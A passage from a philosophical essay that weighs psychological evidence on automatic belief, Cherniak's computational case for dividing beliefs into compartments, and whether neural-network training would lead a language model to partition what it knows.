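| "Hopi" sentences | 55 | 58 | 55 | 35 |
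| Smiles | 60 | 65 | 65 | 35 |

The errors go in the direction Spinoza's view predicts. Half the time, the women learned that a smile was fake before they saw it, and the warning didn't seem to help. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to choose to take in a claim sceptically. That would strongly support Egan's argument, since it means that people can't refuse a belief even when warned that it's false. But the conclusion depends on finding no difference among 18 women, each of whom saw one interrupted fake smile with a warning and one without, so the experiment could only have detected a large difference.

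Forgetting could also explain the results for smiles. After an interruption, the women judged 65 per cent of the real smiles and 65 per cent of the fake ones to be real, so their answers did not reflect what they had learned about each man. The tone may have made them forget this information and judge by the smile alone. A Cartesian mind could give the same answers, knowing that it had forgotten the label and guessing because it had to answer.

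The Hopi experiment also has this problem, although it offered buttons for "no information" and "never seen". "No information" meant that no signal word had followed the sentence, so a student who remembered that there had been a word, but not which one, had no accurate button to press.

Simple forgetting can also explain these results. Suppose the tone wiped out 36 per cent of what the students would have remembered, whether the word was "true" or "false". Suppose also that students who had forgotten the word answered "true" 63 per cent of the time and otherwise pressed one of the buttons for not knowing. These two values were chosen to fit the 58 and 35 per cent in the table, so the students' mistakes provide the test. With these values, interrupted students would call 36 per cent of the false sentences true and 14 per cent of the true ones false. The actual figures were 33 and 17.

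Gilbert and colleagues argued that guessing did not explain their results. Of the sentences they had never seen, students wrongly called 8 per cent false and only 3 per cent true, so they had no general habit of guessing "true". They also took no longer to answer about interrupted sentences, though they might have if they were unsure. These checks are useful but not conclusive. Students may lean towards "true" only for familiar sentences, including those they have looked at for eight seconds. People can also guess quickly, so the response times don't rule out guessing.

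In the third experiment, which had no interruptions, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged some statements about glarks and speed-read others. If they had speed-read a false statement about ten seconds before judging it, they judged it correctly 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.1 per cent otherwise. Speed-reading true statements raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent. So reading a claim pushes people towards believing it, but they still rejected most of the false ones. The effect could be a faint automatic belief or, again, familiarity.

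A later study is more useful for Egan's purposes because the false claims affected a decision. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports containing false statements. Marsh and Yang (2017) describe how participants played the judge. The colour of the text showed which statements were false, and some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. They then recommended prison sentences of up to 20 years. The essay collection Read the Sequences gives the averages:

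- Distracted participants recommended 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 when they made it look better.
- Undistracted participants recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years.

Distraction might have kept people from rejecting what they had automatically believed, or from noticing or remembering the colour. Either way, false information reached a decision that mattered, and Egan's argument needs no more than that. But the false statements shifted the distracted judges' answers by more than five years and the others' by one, so attention removed most of the effect. This is awkward for Egan, who says his reasons for division don't depend on limited processing power. Experiments that work by using up people's attention suggest that this particular weakness does depend on it.

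### Letting people say they aren't sure

Several critics argue that people can understand a claim without believing it. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, object that much of the evidence for a bias towards believing comes from studies that let participants answer only "true" or "false". Street and Kingstone (2017), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, propose instead that people under cognitive load are undecided and, if forced to answer, make an informed guess from the context. They predicted, and found, that people who could say they were unsure would show no bias towards believing.

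Mandelbaum could reply that people who say they are unsure are reporting what they endorse, and that they might have accepted the claim anyway. This protects the hypothesis but makes it much harder to test by asking people questions. The reply also wouldn't help Egan if the acceptance disappeared before it affected any inference or choice, because it would then do no damage and there would be nothing to quarantine.

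Whether people forget that a statement is false also depends on its content. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found that interrupting people made them forget that a statement was false, but only when its falsity was uninformative. For example, learning that it's false that a twyrin is a doctor leaves you with no idea what a twyrin is, while learning that it's false that your neighbour owns a television lets you picture her house without one. In a second experiment, people recognised words implied by a statement faster if they knew it was true than if they knew it was false or had no idea. If people represented an unassessed claim the same way as a true one, those who had no idea should have been as fast as those who knew it was true.

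When claims are about nonsense words or imaginary animals, people also can't use what they already know to reject false ones. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann used claims about the real world and found that people with firm relevant beliefs could reject false claims even while doing a second task. The second task produced Gilbert's pattern only when those beliefs were weak. In other experiments, they asked people only whether a word was spelled correctly, and people were slower to say yes when the word completed an obviously false sentence. The task didn't require them to judge whether the sentence was true, so people seem to check claims against background knowledge quickly and partly involuntarily.

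That result undermines step 2 of Egan's argument as a general claim about testimony, because people can reject claims that conflict with what they know. The exceptions are claims they know little about, and for those a suitable credence would again work as well as a divided mind.

Mercier's (2017) review cites Gilbert's 1990 paper as an example of widespread claims that people are gullible, which he thinks are overstated. He argues that people check what they hear against their existing beliefs and their trust in the speaker, and that they are especially slow to accept claims that would lead them to act against their own interests. If he is right about this last point, the beliefs people accept most easily are also the ones that do the least harm. There would then be less need for damage control, at least for beliefs that come from other people.

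### Oil paint in the warehouse

Egan has better evidence in experiments where people know that a claim is false and use it anyway. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a 1994 experiment in which Johnson and Seifert gave participants thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. The fifth message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth said that there hadn't been any. After ten minutes on another task, participants answered questions about the fire. Asked what could have caused the toxic fumes, one person wrote "Burning paint". Of those who had seen the correction, 90 per cent still referred to the paint or the gas in their answers, though over 90 per cent could recall the correction when asked. On average, 4.9 of their ten inferences fitted the claim that the cans and cylinders had been there.

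This shows that a correction can fail to remove a claim from someone's thinking, even when the person remembers the correction. It doesn't show automatic belief, because the participants had no reason to doubt the fifth message when they read it, and a careful Cartesian would probably have accepted it too.

To explain this result, Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people may store the cans in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction, which offered no other cause, in a separate fragment. People would then use the first fragment to answer questions about causes and the second to answer questions about corrections. They find a similar split in a 1992 study by Anderson and Kellam, in which people imagined how firefighting might be connected with avoiding risk and then saw data that contradicted what they had imagined. Their answers to abstract questions matched the data, but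 their answers about concrete cases matched their original idea.

People might instead store the claim and the correction together, and a question about toxic fumes might bring the paint to mind more readily than the news that there was no paint. Without the cans, the participants also had no good explanation for the fumes, and they may have preferred a discredited explanation to none. These accounts are hard to tell apart, for the reason Bendaña and Mandelbaum give in their footnote about badly organised and badly searched information. But an access table would look the same on any of them, because the correction is available for one kind of question and not for another.

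In the warehouse case, people's beliefs were divided in the wrong place for the damage-control argument. The false claim guided answers about why the fire was so intense and why it spread, the questions where it was most likely to mislead people. The correction mostly guided answers about corrections. If either was quarantined, it was the correction. This corresponds to the agent in the predator example that believes in the predator only where that belief does harm.

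*Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews the wider evidence on what researchers call continued influence. One example is the false belief that childhood vaccines cause autism, which led some parents to refuse them. Some of these parents may have distrusted doctors and rejected the correction, in which case their beliefs weren't divided. The warehouse experiment is a cleaner case because its participants had no stake in the cans and could recall the correction.

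### Suicide notes and Scottish skirts

Mandelbaum cites an experiment in which the warning came first, to answer the objection that people in the warehouse experiment learned the truth too late, after the false claim had become part of their picture of the fire. In an earlier study, Ross and colleagues asked people to pick out the real suicide note from each of 25 pairs. They told some people that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 7, and then revealed that the scores were invented. People given high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and people given low scores still thought they were worse.

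Wegner and colleagues repeated this but told participants beforehand that the scores would be bogus. Participants had no reason to doubt the warning, but it made no difference, and the scores still affected their opinion of themselves. This is the closest thing in the literature to a belief that people can't refuse. A memory effect is possible here too, since anyone who has just read "24 out of 25" has a high number in mind when asked to estimate a score.

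Mandelbaum proposes that people believe the scores automatically and lack the mental energy to override them in a fairly fast-paced experiment. If so, this is another limitation that more processing power might fix. The result would support Egan's version of the argument better if the scores still affected people who had plenty of time to think.

Rereading a statement can also make people more inclined to believe it, even when they know it's false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a sentence is easier to read the second time and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In a 2015 study, Fazio and colleagues gave people the statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Reading it made them more likely to rate it as true later, even if they could correctly say what the skirt is called. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who describe the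 study, report that after one repetition people judged about half of such known falsehoods to be true.

They take this as evidence that people have contradictory beliefs in separate fragments. It does look like Lucille's trouble with Gretl, because people answer one form of question correctly and not another. But people could have a single stored fact about kilts and fail to look it up when a sentence seems familiar. The repeated statement would then leave behind only a feeling of familiarity, which is a memory effect, and there would be no second belief to contain.

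The illusory truth effect isn't good evidence for automatic acceptance either. If understanding a sentence were enough to make someone fully believe it, it is hard to see what a second reading would add. Mandelbaum's graded version fits the effect better, since each reading could raise the person's credence a little. But it then needs to be explained why the credence starts low enough to rise and is still high enough to affect behaviour.

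### If acceptance is easy but not automatic

The experiments suggest that people accept claims easily, but check them well when they have relevant knowledge and some attention to spare. They also suggest that a claim can keep influencing people's conclusions after they reject it. Egan's premise that people can't refuse certain beliefs is too strong for most of what we hear from others. It is still plausible that people fail to refuse some false claims, but this weaker premise supports a smaller benefit from a divided mind.

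The predator example shows how much smaller the advantage of being divided could be. The agent that believed in the predator everywhere scored 5.6 and the well-divided agent scored 9.1, a difference of 3.5. Suppose that in a share *a* of cases a unified agent corrects its confidence before it plans, and in the rest it believes outright. Its average score is 5.6 + 3.5*a*, so the advantage of being divided is 3.5(1 − *a*). If attention cut the influence of false information by about four-fifths for this agent, as it did for the people playing judge, the advantage would fall to about 0.7. This is only a rough illustration, since recommending a prison sentence isn't much like planning around a predator. But *a* should rise with the agent's capacity, so the advantage should shrink, and Egan's reasons for division would depend on processing power after all.

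Perception may be the exception. Gilbert and colleagues point out that drivers see a mirage as oil on the road before they realise what it is, and that an animal would have trouble surviving if it assessed everything it saw before reacting. Part of the problem is speed, so a faster mind could check more before it reacted. But more thinking wouldn't change how an illusion looks, so if Reid was right that perceiving involves believing, Egan's original premise still holds for perception.

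The warehouse experiment suggests another way to keep the premise. Perhaps people can refuse to believe a claim but can't reliably stop using it. That would be enough for the damage-control argument, because a claim can mislead people who wouldn't endorse it. To support Egan's version, though, people would have to keep blaming the paint even when they had unlimited time to answer and had been reminded of the correction, which would show that extra capacity wouldn't fix the problem. If they stopped, the lingering claim would be one more result of hurried or badly cued memory.

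## How does dividing beliefs make thinking and updating cheaper?

The argument about processing starts from the limits that Egan sets aside. People can think about only a few things at a time and often have to decide quickly, so they can't go through everything they believe before each choice. If they group their beliefs by subject and use one group at a time, they have less to search, check for contradictions and revise when they learn something new.

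Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, based the argument on how human memory works. His conclusion is in one respect stronger than Egan's, because he holds that a creature with a memory like ours couldn't be rational at all without some division.

### A match over the petrol tank

In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he lights a match and looks inside. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol, since he uses matches to light bonfires. He also knows that the match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch the tip, and he doesn't want to die. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed the belief that a flame can ignite petrol under something like "means of ignition" and the belief that the match has a flame under "means of illumination". Smith needed light, so he looked under illumination and never had both beliefs in mind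 at once.

This explanation relies on a standard psychological model of memory. Short-term memory holds about six items and loses them in less than half a minute unless the person keeps repeating them. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but the beliefs in it can't serve as premises or affect what a person does until the person recalls them to short-term memory.

People can therefore act on their beliefs only if they recall the right ones in time. They have too many beliefs to search them all before the chance to act passes, and recalling a few at random would be useless. Cherniak concludes that they must search only a part of memory that is likely to be relevant, so memory must be divided into parts, which he calls compartments. Items within a compartment must bear on each other more often than items in different compartments do. Two beliefs are in different compartments if a person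 tends not to recall them together, so division is a matter of degree.

Cherniak gives a similar explanation for a delay in the history of medicine. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria growing. Cherniak thinks they had filed the first fact as laboratory lore about contamination and the second as theory. This is a conjecture, and a microbiologist could have had both facts in mind and found contamination too dull to pursue.

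The claim that people don't search their whole memory also needs better evidence than Cherniak gives. He points out that we often fail to recall things we know, but so would a mind that searched everything at once and sometimes overlooked an item. The argument is strongest if the mind can only look at beliefs one or a few at a time.

### Baltimore and New Brunswick

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, made a crude estimate of how much a person would have to search. He assumed 100,000 entries for words and concepts, 100,000 for general knowledge, 100,000 for goals and 2 million for memories of particular events. A mind that checked a thousand items a second would take 38 minutes to get through all 2.3 million.

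If the mind instead sorted them into about 1,500 labelled fragments of about 1,500 items each, it could read every label and then everything in one fragment in about three seconds. Much larger fragments would take too long to read, while much smaller ones would mean more labels, and the item it needed would more often be in a different fragment. Cherniak notes that nesting fragments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With ten headings at each of seven levels, the mind would read only 70 headings, but if it chose correctly 95 per cent of the time at each level, it would reach the right place only 70 per cent of the time.

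Egan gives the example of driving around Baltimore, when he doesn't need his beliefs about New Brunswick, New Jersey. Given limited processing power, he is doing well if he can use his beliefs about each city while he is there, and very badly if he can use only his beliefs about the other.

If he has 1,000 beliefs about each city, both patterns let him consider 1,000 instead of 2,000, but in the reverse pattern all 1,000 are useless. The saving is worth having only because something leads him to the right fragment, and a mistake does little harm only if he can notice it. If he opens the wrong fragment one time in ten, sees at once that the street names don't match and switches, he considers 1,100 beliefs on average. Smith's mistake is more serious because nothing warns him before the petrol ignites.

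This raises the question of how anyone can pick the right fragment without first looking inside it. David Hume, who marvelled at how readily useful ideas come to mind, credited "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Cherniak answers that the way beliefs are sorted makes this possible. Some of the sorting comes from natural selection, some from culture and much from the person's own habits. The best sorting depends on what the person wants to know. If two beliefs together imply something useful, there is a reason to keep them together. Contradictory beliefs are relevant to each other whatever the person wants to know, but a mind can't group them on that basis until it has found the contradiction.

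### Forty beliefs

The work of checking for contradictions can grow much faster than the work of searching. The simplest complete method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for a set of claims, one per row. A person's beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true.

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, which is about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. He took the universe to be 20 billion years old, so a computer running since the big bang would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. A table for 138 independent claims has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not have finished it. If the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated, the largest table the computer could have finished has 136 claims instead of 137.

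To see what division saves in a smaller case, suppose a mind has one belief about each of forty logically independent yes-or-no questions. It could hold all forty beliefs together or divide them into four fragments of ten.

| What the mind has to handle | One body of forty | Four fragments of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows in the truth tables | 1,099,511,627,776 | 4,096 |
| Pairs of beliefs to compare | 780 | 180 |
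| Sets of three to compare | 9,880 | 480 |

At a billion rows a second, the single table takes about 18 minutes and the four small ones take about four millionths of a second.

The division saves this effort because the mind never compares the other 600 pairs, so two beliefs in different fragments can contradict each other indefinitely. The mind also misses useful conclusions that need a premise from each of two fragments, as Smith did. Even comparing all 780 pairs wouldn't catch every inconsistency. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton would pass, because any two of them can be true together, but all three can't.

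Cherniak thinks it is reasonable to live with some undetected contradictions, and he applies this to the preface paradox. Someone who believes that at least one of their other beliefs is false has an inconsistent set of beliefs, because they can't all be true together. But that belief is probably right. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of forty independent beliefs should be about 87 per cent sure that at least one is mistaken. Cherniak argues that a person with a huge number of beliefs probably has contradictions among them already, so they lose little by accepting one more, and that trying to remove every error would be a poor use of their time.

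Dividing beliefs by subject doesn't make truth tables practical for people, either. Someone who knows Baltimore well probably has more than 138 independent beliefs about it, so even Cherniak's computer couldn't check that one fragment with a truth table. In his model, people do their careful checking on the half-dozen beliefs they have in mind at once, which takes a table of only about 64 rows. The argument that dividing beliefs saves processing gives no reason to expect a large fragment to be consistent, although philosophers usually describe every fragment that way.

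### How hard is the problem really?

A mind might have a less wasteful way to check its beliefs for consistency than a truth table. Computer scientists call a problem tractable, and put it in the class P, if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to verify. Checking beliefs for consistency is in NP when they are built from simple claims with "and", "or" and "not", because it is easy to see whether a proposed row of the truth table makes every belief true. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others.

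Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open conjecture. The conjecture is also about the worst cases. Programs now routinely settle practical consistency problems with many thousands of claims by exploiting structure in those problems.

Beliefs that use "all" and "some" are even harder to check for contradictions. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every set of premises in the standard logic of such claims, whether a given conclusion follows from them. Even with unlimited processing power, an agent would have no method that always determines whether its beliefs are consistent. Dividing its beliefs would reduce the number it had to consider together, but a single fragment could pose the same problem.

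### What the news reaches

Updating takes a lot of computation when an agent has degrees of confidence. To represent every possible dependence among its credences about forty yes-or-no questions, it needs a number for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of answers, minus one because the numbers must add up to 1. When it learns that a claim is true, it sets the credence of every combination in which the claim is false to zero and scales up the rest, which changes about 1.1 trillion numbers. If it divides the questions into four separate fragments of ten, it needs only 4,092 numbers, and news that reaches one fragment changes only about 1,000 of them.

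Again, the agent saves effort by leaving something out, in this case any update to the other three fragments. This is harmless if nothing in them depends on the news, as with a road closure in Baltimore and a trip across New Brunswick, but not in a case like the power cut.

An agent could avoid this by copying widely useful beliefs into every fragment, but larger fragments take more computation to check. Suppose twelve of the forty beliefs are useful everywhere. The other 28 divide into four groups of seven, and each group also gets a copy of the twelve, so each fragment has 19 beliefs. The four truth tables now have about 2.1 million rows in total instead of 4,096. If one of the twelve turns out to be false, the agent has to correct it in four places, and missing one creates a new contradiction. So division works best for beliefs that matter to only one subject.

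### Leaving a few links in place

An agent can get nearly all of the reduction in the number of credences without strictly dividing its beliefs, if most of them bear directly on only a few others. Computer scientists represent this with a belief network, in which each claim is linked to the claims it directly depends on. The network includes a credence for each claim given each combination of truth values for the claims it depends on.

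The four fragments of ten can be joined in a chain, with one link between each fragment and the next. If claims in different fragments bear on one another only through these links, the agent needs 4,095 numbers instead of 4,092. Each link adds one number because it replaces a single credence, such as how likely the computer is to have power, with two, one for when the house has power and one for when it doesn't. When the agent learns something in the first fragment, it works out the new credence at the near end of the link and uses it to update the second, so news of the power cut changes its credence that the computer has power. This takes more work than updating only one fragment, but the agent can put off updating the others until it needs them.

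So cutting the last links between fragments saves almost no storage, and a strict partition gives the right credences only when claims in different fragments have no bearing on one another.

Sparse links also let the agent stop updating early with little error. In a chain where each claim has credence 0.9 if the claim before it is true and 0.2 if it is false, the agent's credence in the second claim will be 0.7 higher if it learns that the first is true than if it learns that the first is false. This difference shrinks to 0.49 for the third claim and to less than 0.03 for the eleventh, so an agent that stopped updating after ten links would make only a small error. The cutoff depends only on distance from the first claim, since every link is equally strong.

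This works because the links are few and well placed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard for belief networks in general. The standard exact methods group together claims that the agent can't treat separately, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. In a chain, each group contains two claims. In a network where most claims link directly to most others, one group may contain nearly all of them, and the agent again has to work with about a trillion numbers.

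It isn't clear how sparsely a person's beliefs are linked. Quine held that they form a web in which a change in any part can require changes elsewhere, and unexpected connections are often the most valuable. A microbiologist whose network had no link between contamination and the theory of bacterial growth would have missed penicillin, as would one who kept the two in separate fragments. Using sparse links instead of fragments keeps known connections from being ignored, but it doesn't help anyone find new ones.

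### Other ways to save effort

Approximation is another option. Cherniak thought that any computer program for the whole human mind would have to be "quick-and-dirty", by which he meant fast enough to use but not guaranteed to be correct or complete.

An agent with forty beliefs and time for 180 comparisons could check pairs chosen at random from all 780. It would then have a 23 per cent chance of finding any given contradictory pair. Checking only within the four fragments would find more contradictions on average if more than 23 per cent of contradictory pairs have both beliefs in the same fragment, which is likely when the beliefs are grouped by subject. If the agent assigned beliefs to fragments at random, it would expect to find no more contradictions than by checking random pairs.

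But if the random checker kept track of the pairs it had compared and chose new ones each day, it would get through all 780 in five days, while the fragmented agent would check the same 180 every day. An agent could also do both, using its fragments when it was in a hurry and comparing beliefs across them when it had time. People can do something like this when prompted. William McGuire, a psychologist whose work Cherniak discusses, proposed in 1960 that merely asking people to state their related beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent.

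Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating credences to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard for belief networks in general. An agent that approximates therefore still has to rely on its problems having structure that makes them easier than the worst cases, or accept answers without a guarantee.

An agent can also save effort by not storing what it can work out. Someone who believes that Baltimore has a harbour doesn't need to store the belief that either Baltimore has a harbour or the moon is made of cheese, or any of the endless other conclusions that follow just as trivially. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) treats the beliefs that go beyond what an agent has explicitly learned as the output of a finite computation. An agent built this way stores a modest number of beliefs and draws further conclusions only when it needs them to answer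 a question.

Inference on demand limits how much an agent stores, and it also makes revision easier. An agent that stores a conclusion and later drops the belief behind it has to find and drop the conclusion too. An agent that derives the conclusion afresh each time doesn't, but it has to repeat the work. It also still has to bring the right premises to mind, and inference on demand doesn't determine where it looks for them, so Smith would have the same problem.

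A mind could decide where to look without fragments if some items were easier to recall than others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist John Anderson predicted the results of memory experiments from a model of how the environment creates demand for particular items. Someone with such a mind would easily recall facts about Baltimore while there, because they are likely to need them, but would recall facts about New Brunswick slowly. A fact about both cities, such as a friend's move from one to the other, wouldn't need to be in either group. The same kind of failure as before is still possible, because a belief that is rarely useful but vital today may not come to mind in time.

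Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, defends a stricter kind of division. He addresses the frame problem, which is how to decide when to stop considering evidence and accept or reject a belief. He argues that people solve it with specialised mental mechanisms, each using only limited information, and with rules of thumb. This would make revising beliefs feasible, but he accepts that some false beliefs would then be practically impossible to revise and some contradictions impossible to repair. He thinks research on memory distortions and delusions supports this.

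That is a much more serious drawback than Cherniak's version has. Smith would see the danger if someone mentioned petrol and flames together. Saving effort explains why he doesn't think of both beliefs when he is in a hurry, but not why a person would still be unable to connect two beliefs with both in mind and time to spare. If people have contradictions like that, something else must explain them, perhaps the way their mental mechanisms developed or a benefit such as quarantine.

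### What a limited agent needs

Cherniak recognises that too much division is as bad as too little. A mind with too many small, sharply separated compartments would miss so many connections that it would become a set of unrelated beliefs. One with a few large compartments, each used in its own kind of situation, would start to look like two people. A mind could also have the right amount of division but in the wrong places. Cherniak says his argument shows only that human memory needs some arrangement of this kind, not that the one it has is the best.

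Even so, the word "compartment" can suggest more than Cherniak has established. A limited agent needs locality, which means that each decision, check or update uses only a small part of what the agent believes. Separate fragments provide this, but so do sparse links and graded recall. Cherniak's definition covers even a mind with graded recall, since two beliefs are in different compartments if people merely tend not to recall them together. His conclusion is plausible on that definition, but such compartments are very different from the fragments in Egan's account, which can hold conflicting beliefs about the same thing and respond to different evidence.

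The two arguments would also put the divisions in different places. To save effort, a mind should separate subjects that rarely matter to each other. It has no reason to store opposing answers to the same question, and its Baltimore beliefs and New Brunswick beliefs can all be true together. To limit damage, it should separate beliefs by how reliably it formed them, even when they are about the same shape in the same patch of grass. Contradictions between fragments are therefore accidental when the divisions exist to save effort, but can be necessary when they exist to limit damage.

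More processing power weakens the case for division, but by different amounts for different tasks. An agent that became 1,024 times faster could, in the same time, search 1,024 times as many beliefs one by one or compare every pair in a set 32 times as large, but a truth-table check could cover only ten more claims. A faster agent therefore has less reason to divide its memory for searching, unless the number of its beliefs grows as quickly as its speed. It still can't check everything exactly, but it can use the extra speed to compare beliefs across subjects, which a strict partition would prevent. This conclusion could differ for an agent limited by something other than search time, as a neural network may be.

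## Would training lead a neural network to partition what it knows?

Training probably leads networks to divide some of what they know, but the two arguments about human minds explain little of this. Training changes a network only in ways that improve its predictions of text. Keeping errors from spreading improves those predictions only in special cases, and filing facts by subject saves no search time, because a standard network doesn't search. A better reason to expect division is that training text comes from many sources that contradict one another, so a network will predict the text better if its answers depend on which source it is imitating.

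### What gradient descent selects for

A design's benefits explain why it exists only if something selects good designs. Natural selection may have done this for human minds. For a network, gradient descent does this by making small adjustments to the weights during training. It calculates how changing each weight would affect the prediction error, then shifts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The error on each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The error is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 2 bits if p is 0.25.

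This formula has no term for truth or agreement between answers, so gradient descent will produce a divided network only if division lowers the error or arises as a side effect. Gradient descent also moves in small steps from its starting point, so it can miss a better design that those steps don't lead to. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, showed that their models could have shared what they learned across several forms of the same text, but that training from an ordinary starting point didn't produce this sharing.

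Partition is the expected result of training if divided networks have lower error than unified ones, or if gradient descent tends to reach divided networks anyway. It is possible but not expected if divided and unified networks do equally well and the training procedure favours neither. Finding one divided network doesn't show which of these is true. To find out, someone has to change whatever supposedly favours division and see whether the amount of division changes too.

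### False sentences in the training text

Egan assumes that an agent's belief-forming mechanisms produce some false beliefs and that the agent can't refuse them. Both assumptions seem to hold for a language model. Its training text contains many false sentences, and gradient descent makes each sentence in that text more probable, true or false.

But this doesn't leave the network with an outright belief in each sentence. Suppose that of 100 sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is", 90 continue with Canberra and 10 with Sydney, and nothing in the preceding text distinguishes them. The network minimizes its error by giving Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. This is a calibrated credence, at least about what people write, and in the predator example an agent with a calibrated credence gained nothing from being divided. If every source repeats the same mistake, the network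 will give the mistake a probability near 1. That is also the best prediction of the text, so training doesn't push the network to contain the mistake.

Egan's next premise is that in a unified mind one false belief leads to others. Suppose a network learned from a few sentences that Sydney is Australia's capital, and this also raised the probability it gave to parliament meeting there. Nearly all text about the parliament says Canberra, so the network would predict that text badly, and gradient descent would correct the errors directly. The network might end up with "Sydney" in one context and "Canberra" in another, which looks like quarantine.

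This process contains an error only as far as the training text covers its consequences. If no text mentioned where the parliament met, a network in which the mistake had spread would score as well as one in which it hadn't. True claims can also end up isolated, because training doesn't reward the network for drawing conclusions that the text rarely draws. A designer following Egan would give doubtful beliefs less influence than well-supported ones, but gradient descent gives a claim influence wherever that helps to predict text, however well supported the claim is. So training allows errors to be quarantined, but we should expect this only where the text contradicts their consequences.

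### What a network runs short of

The argument that fragmentation saves processing applies to a mind that recalls a few beliefs at a time from a large store. A standard network uses all its weights for every token instead of searching a store, so one with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications per token whether it has learned a thousand facts or ten million. Sorting the facts by subject wouldn't reduce that number. It also wouldn't reduce the work of checking for consistency, because ordinary training never compares the network's answers with one another.

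A network has a fixed number of parameters, or weights, which limits how much it can store. Storing a million facts separately in each of five languages takes five million entries, leaving less room for other facts. A shortage of parameters therefore favours storing each fact once, unlike a shortage of search time, which favours division. A larger network has less need to merge its duplicates, so networks could become more divided as they grow.

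A network also has a limited number of steps, because it has a fixed number of layers and each uses the output of the layers before it. To name the town where the composer of *Finlandia* was born, it has to identify Sibelius and then look up his birthplace, so the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first. If the network stores his birthplace only in its early layers, it can answer a direct question about Sibelius but not the one about *Finlandia*, because by the time it has identified Sibelius, the input has already passed those layers.

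There is no barrier between the two facts in the network, though from outside its failure to combine them looks like Smith's mistake with the match and the petrol tank. A network with a second copy of the birthplace in a later layer would get the answer right. A network that wrote "Sibelius" as part of its reasoning might too, because that word would then pass through every layer from the beginning.

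### When one lesson overwrites another

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training on each set changes the same weights.

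Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for lessons A and B, which list how fast the error on each lesson rises as each weight increases. A training step of size η on lesson A changes the weights from w to w − ηg_A. To a first approximation, the error on lesson B becomes

L_B(w − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(w) − η g_A · g_B.

The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Practising A also improves B if the sum is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. If the lessons depend on entirely different weights, the sum is zero and neither affects the other.

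Separate weights therefore keep conflicting lessons from interfering with each other, but they also keep related lessons from helping each other. The network does best if only lessons that agree share weights. Even conflicting lessons may not need separate weights, because developers mix subjects together in the main training text. Both lessons keep coming back, so gradient descent can settle on weights that suit both, if any exist. Fine-tuning is riskier because it often uses only new material, so training doesn't repair any damage to the old lessons.

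### Many sources, one network

Some lessons conflict because the text itself does. Imagine a herbal remedy that comes up equally often in medical journals and in its sellers' advertisements. Suppose that 5 per cent of the sentences in journals and 70 per cent of those in advertisements say that it works, and the rest say that it doesn't. If a source says "works" with probability p, the lowest average error a network can have on it is

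H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A network that gives the same answer for every source does best with the overall rate of 37.5 per cent, and its average error is H(0.375), or about 0.95 bits. A network that responds to the source can use 5 per cent for journals and 70 per cent for advertisements. Its average error is half of H(0.05) plus half of H(0.7), or about 0.58 bits. Training on sentences about the remedy therefore favours the second network, and would do so even if both networks were much larger. If the sources agreed, responding to the source would not reduce the error, even if they were all wrong.

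We can firmly predict from this that a network's answers will vary with context, but not that its knowledge is divided. The network could have two separate bodies of information about the remedy, one for each sort of text. It could also have a single body that covers what the remedy does, what journals say about it and what its sellers say, much as a historian can know what both sides in a war claimed. Both designs predict the training text equally well, but they can lead to different answers after the network learns something new. Suppose developers fine-tune the network on journal articles reporting that the remedy damages the liver. A network with a single body of information can use this finding whenever someone asks about the remedy, whereas a network with two might use it only in text that resembles a journal.

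Scarce parameters favour a single body of knowledge if the sources mostly agree. If two sources give the same answers to 950 of 1,000 questions, storing a complete set for each takes 2,000 answers, while storing the shared answers once and the 50 exceptions twice takes 1,050. So conflict between sources is a reason to expect a network's answers to depend on context, but it makes a partition of the underlying knowledge only possible, not expected.

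### What would tell the explanations apart

A network might be divided because division saves resources, keeps errors from spreading, or helps the network match many sources. These hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when developers change the network, the data or the training.

| Why the network is divided | If capacity grows | If the data become more reliable | If training rewards consistent answers |
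| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving resources | More steps let it combine more facts, but more parameters reduce the pressure to merge duplicates | No change | Answers agree more, using up parameters or steps |
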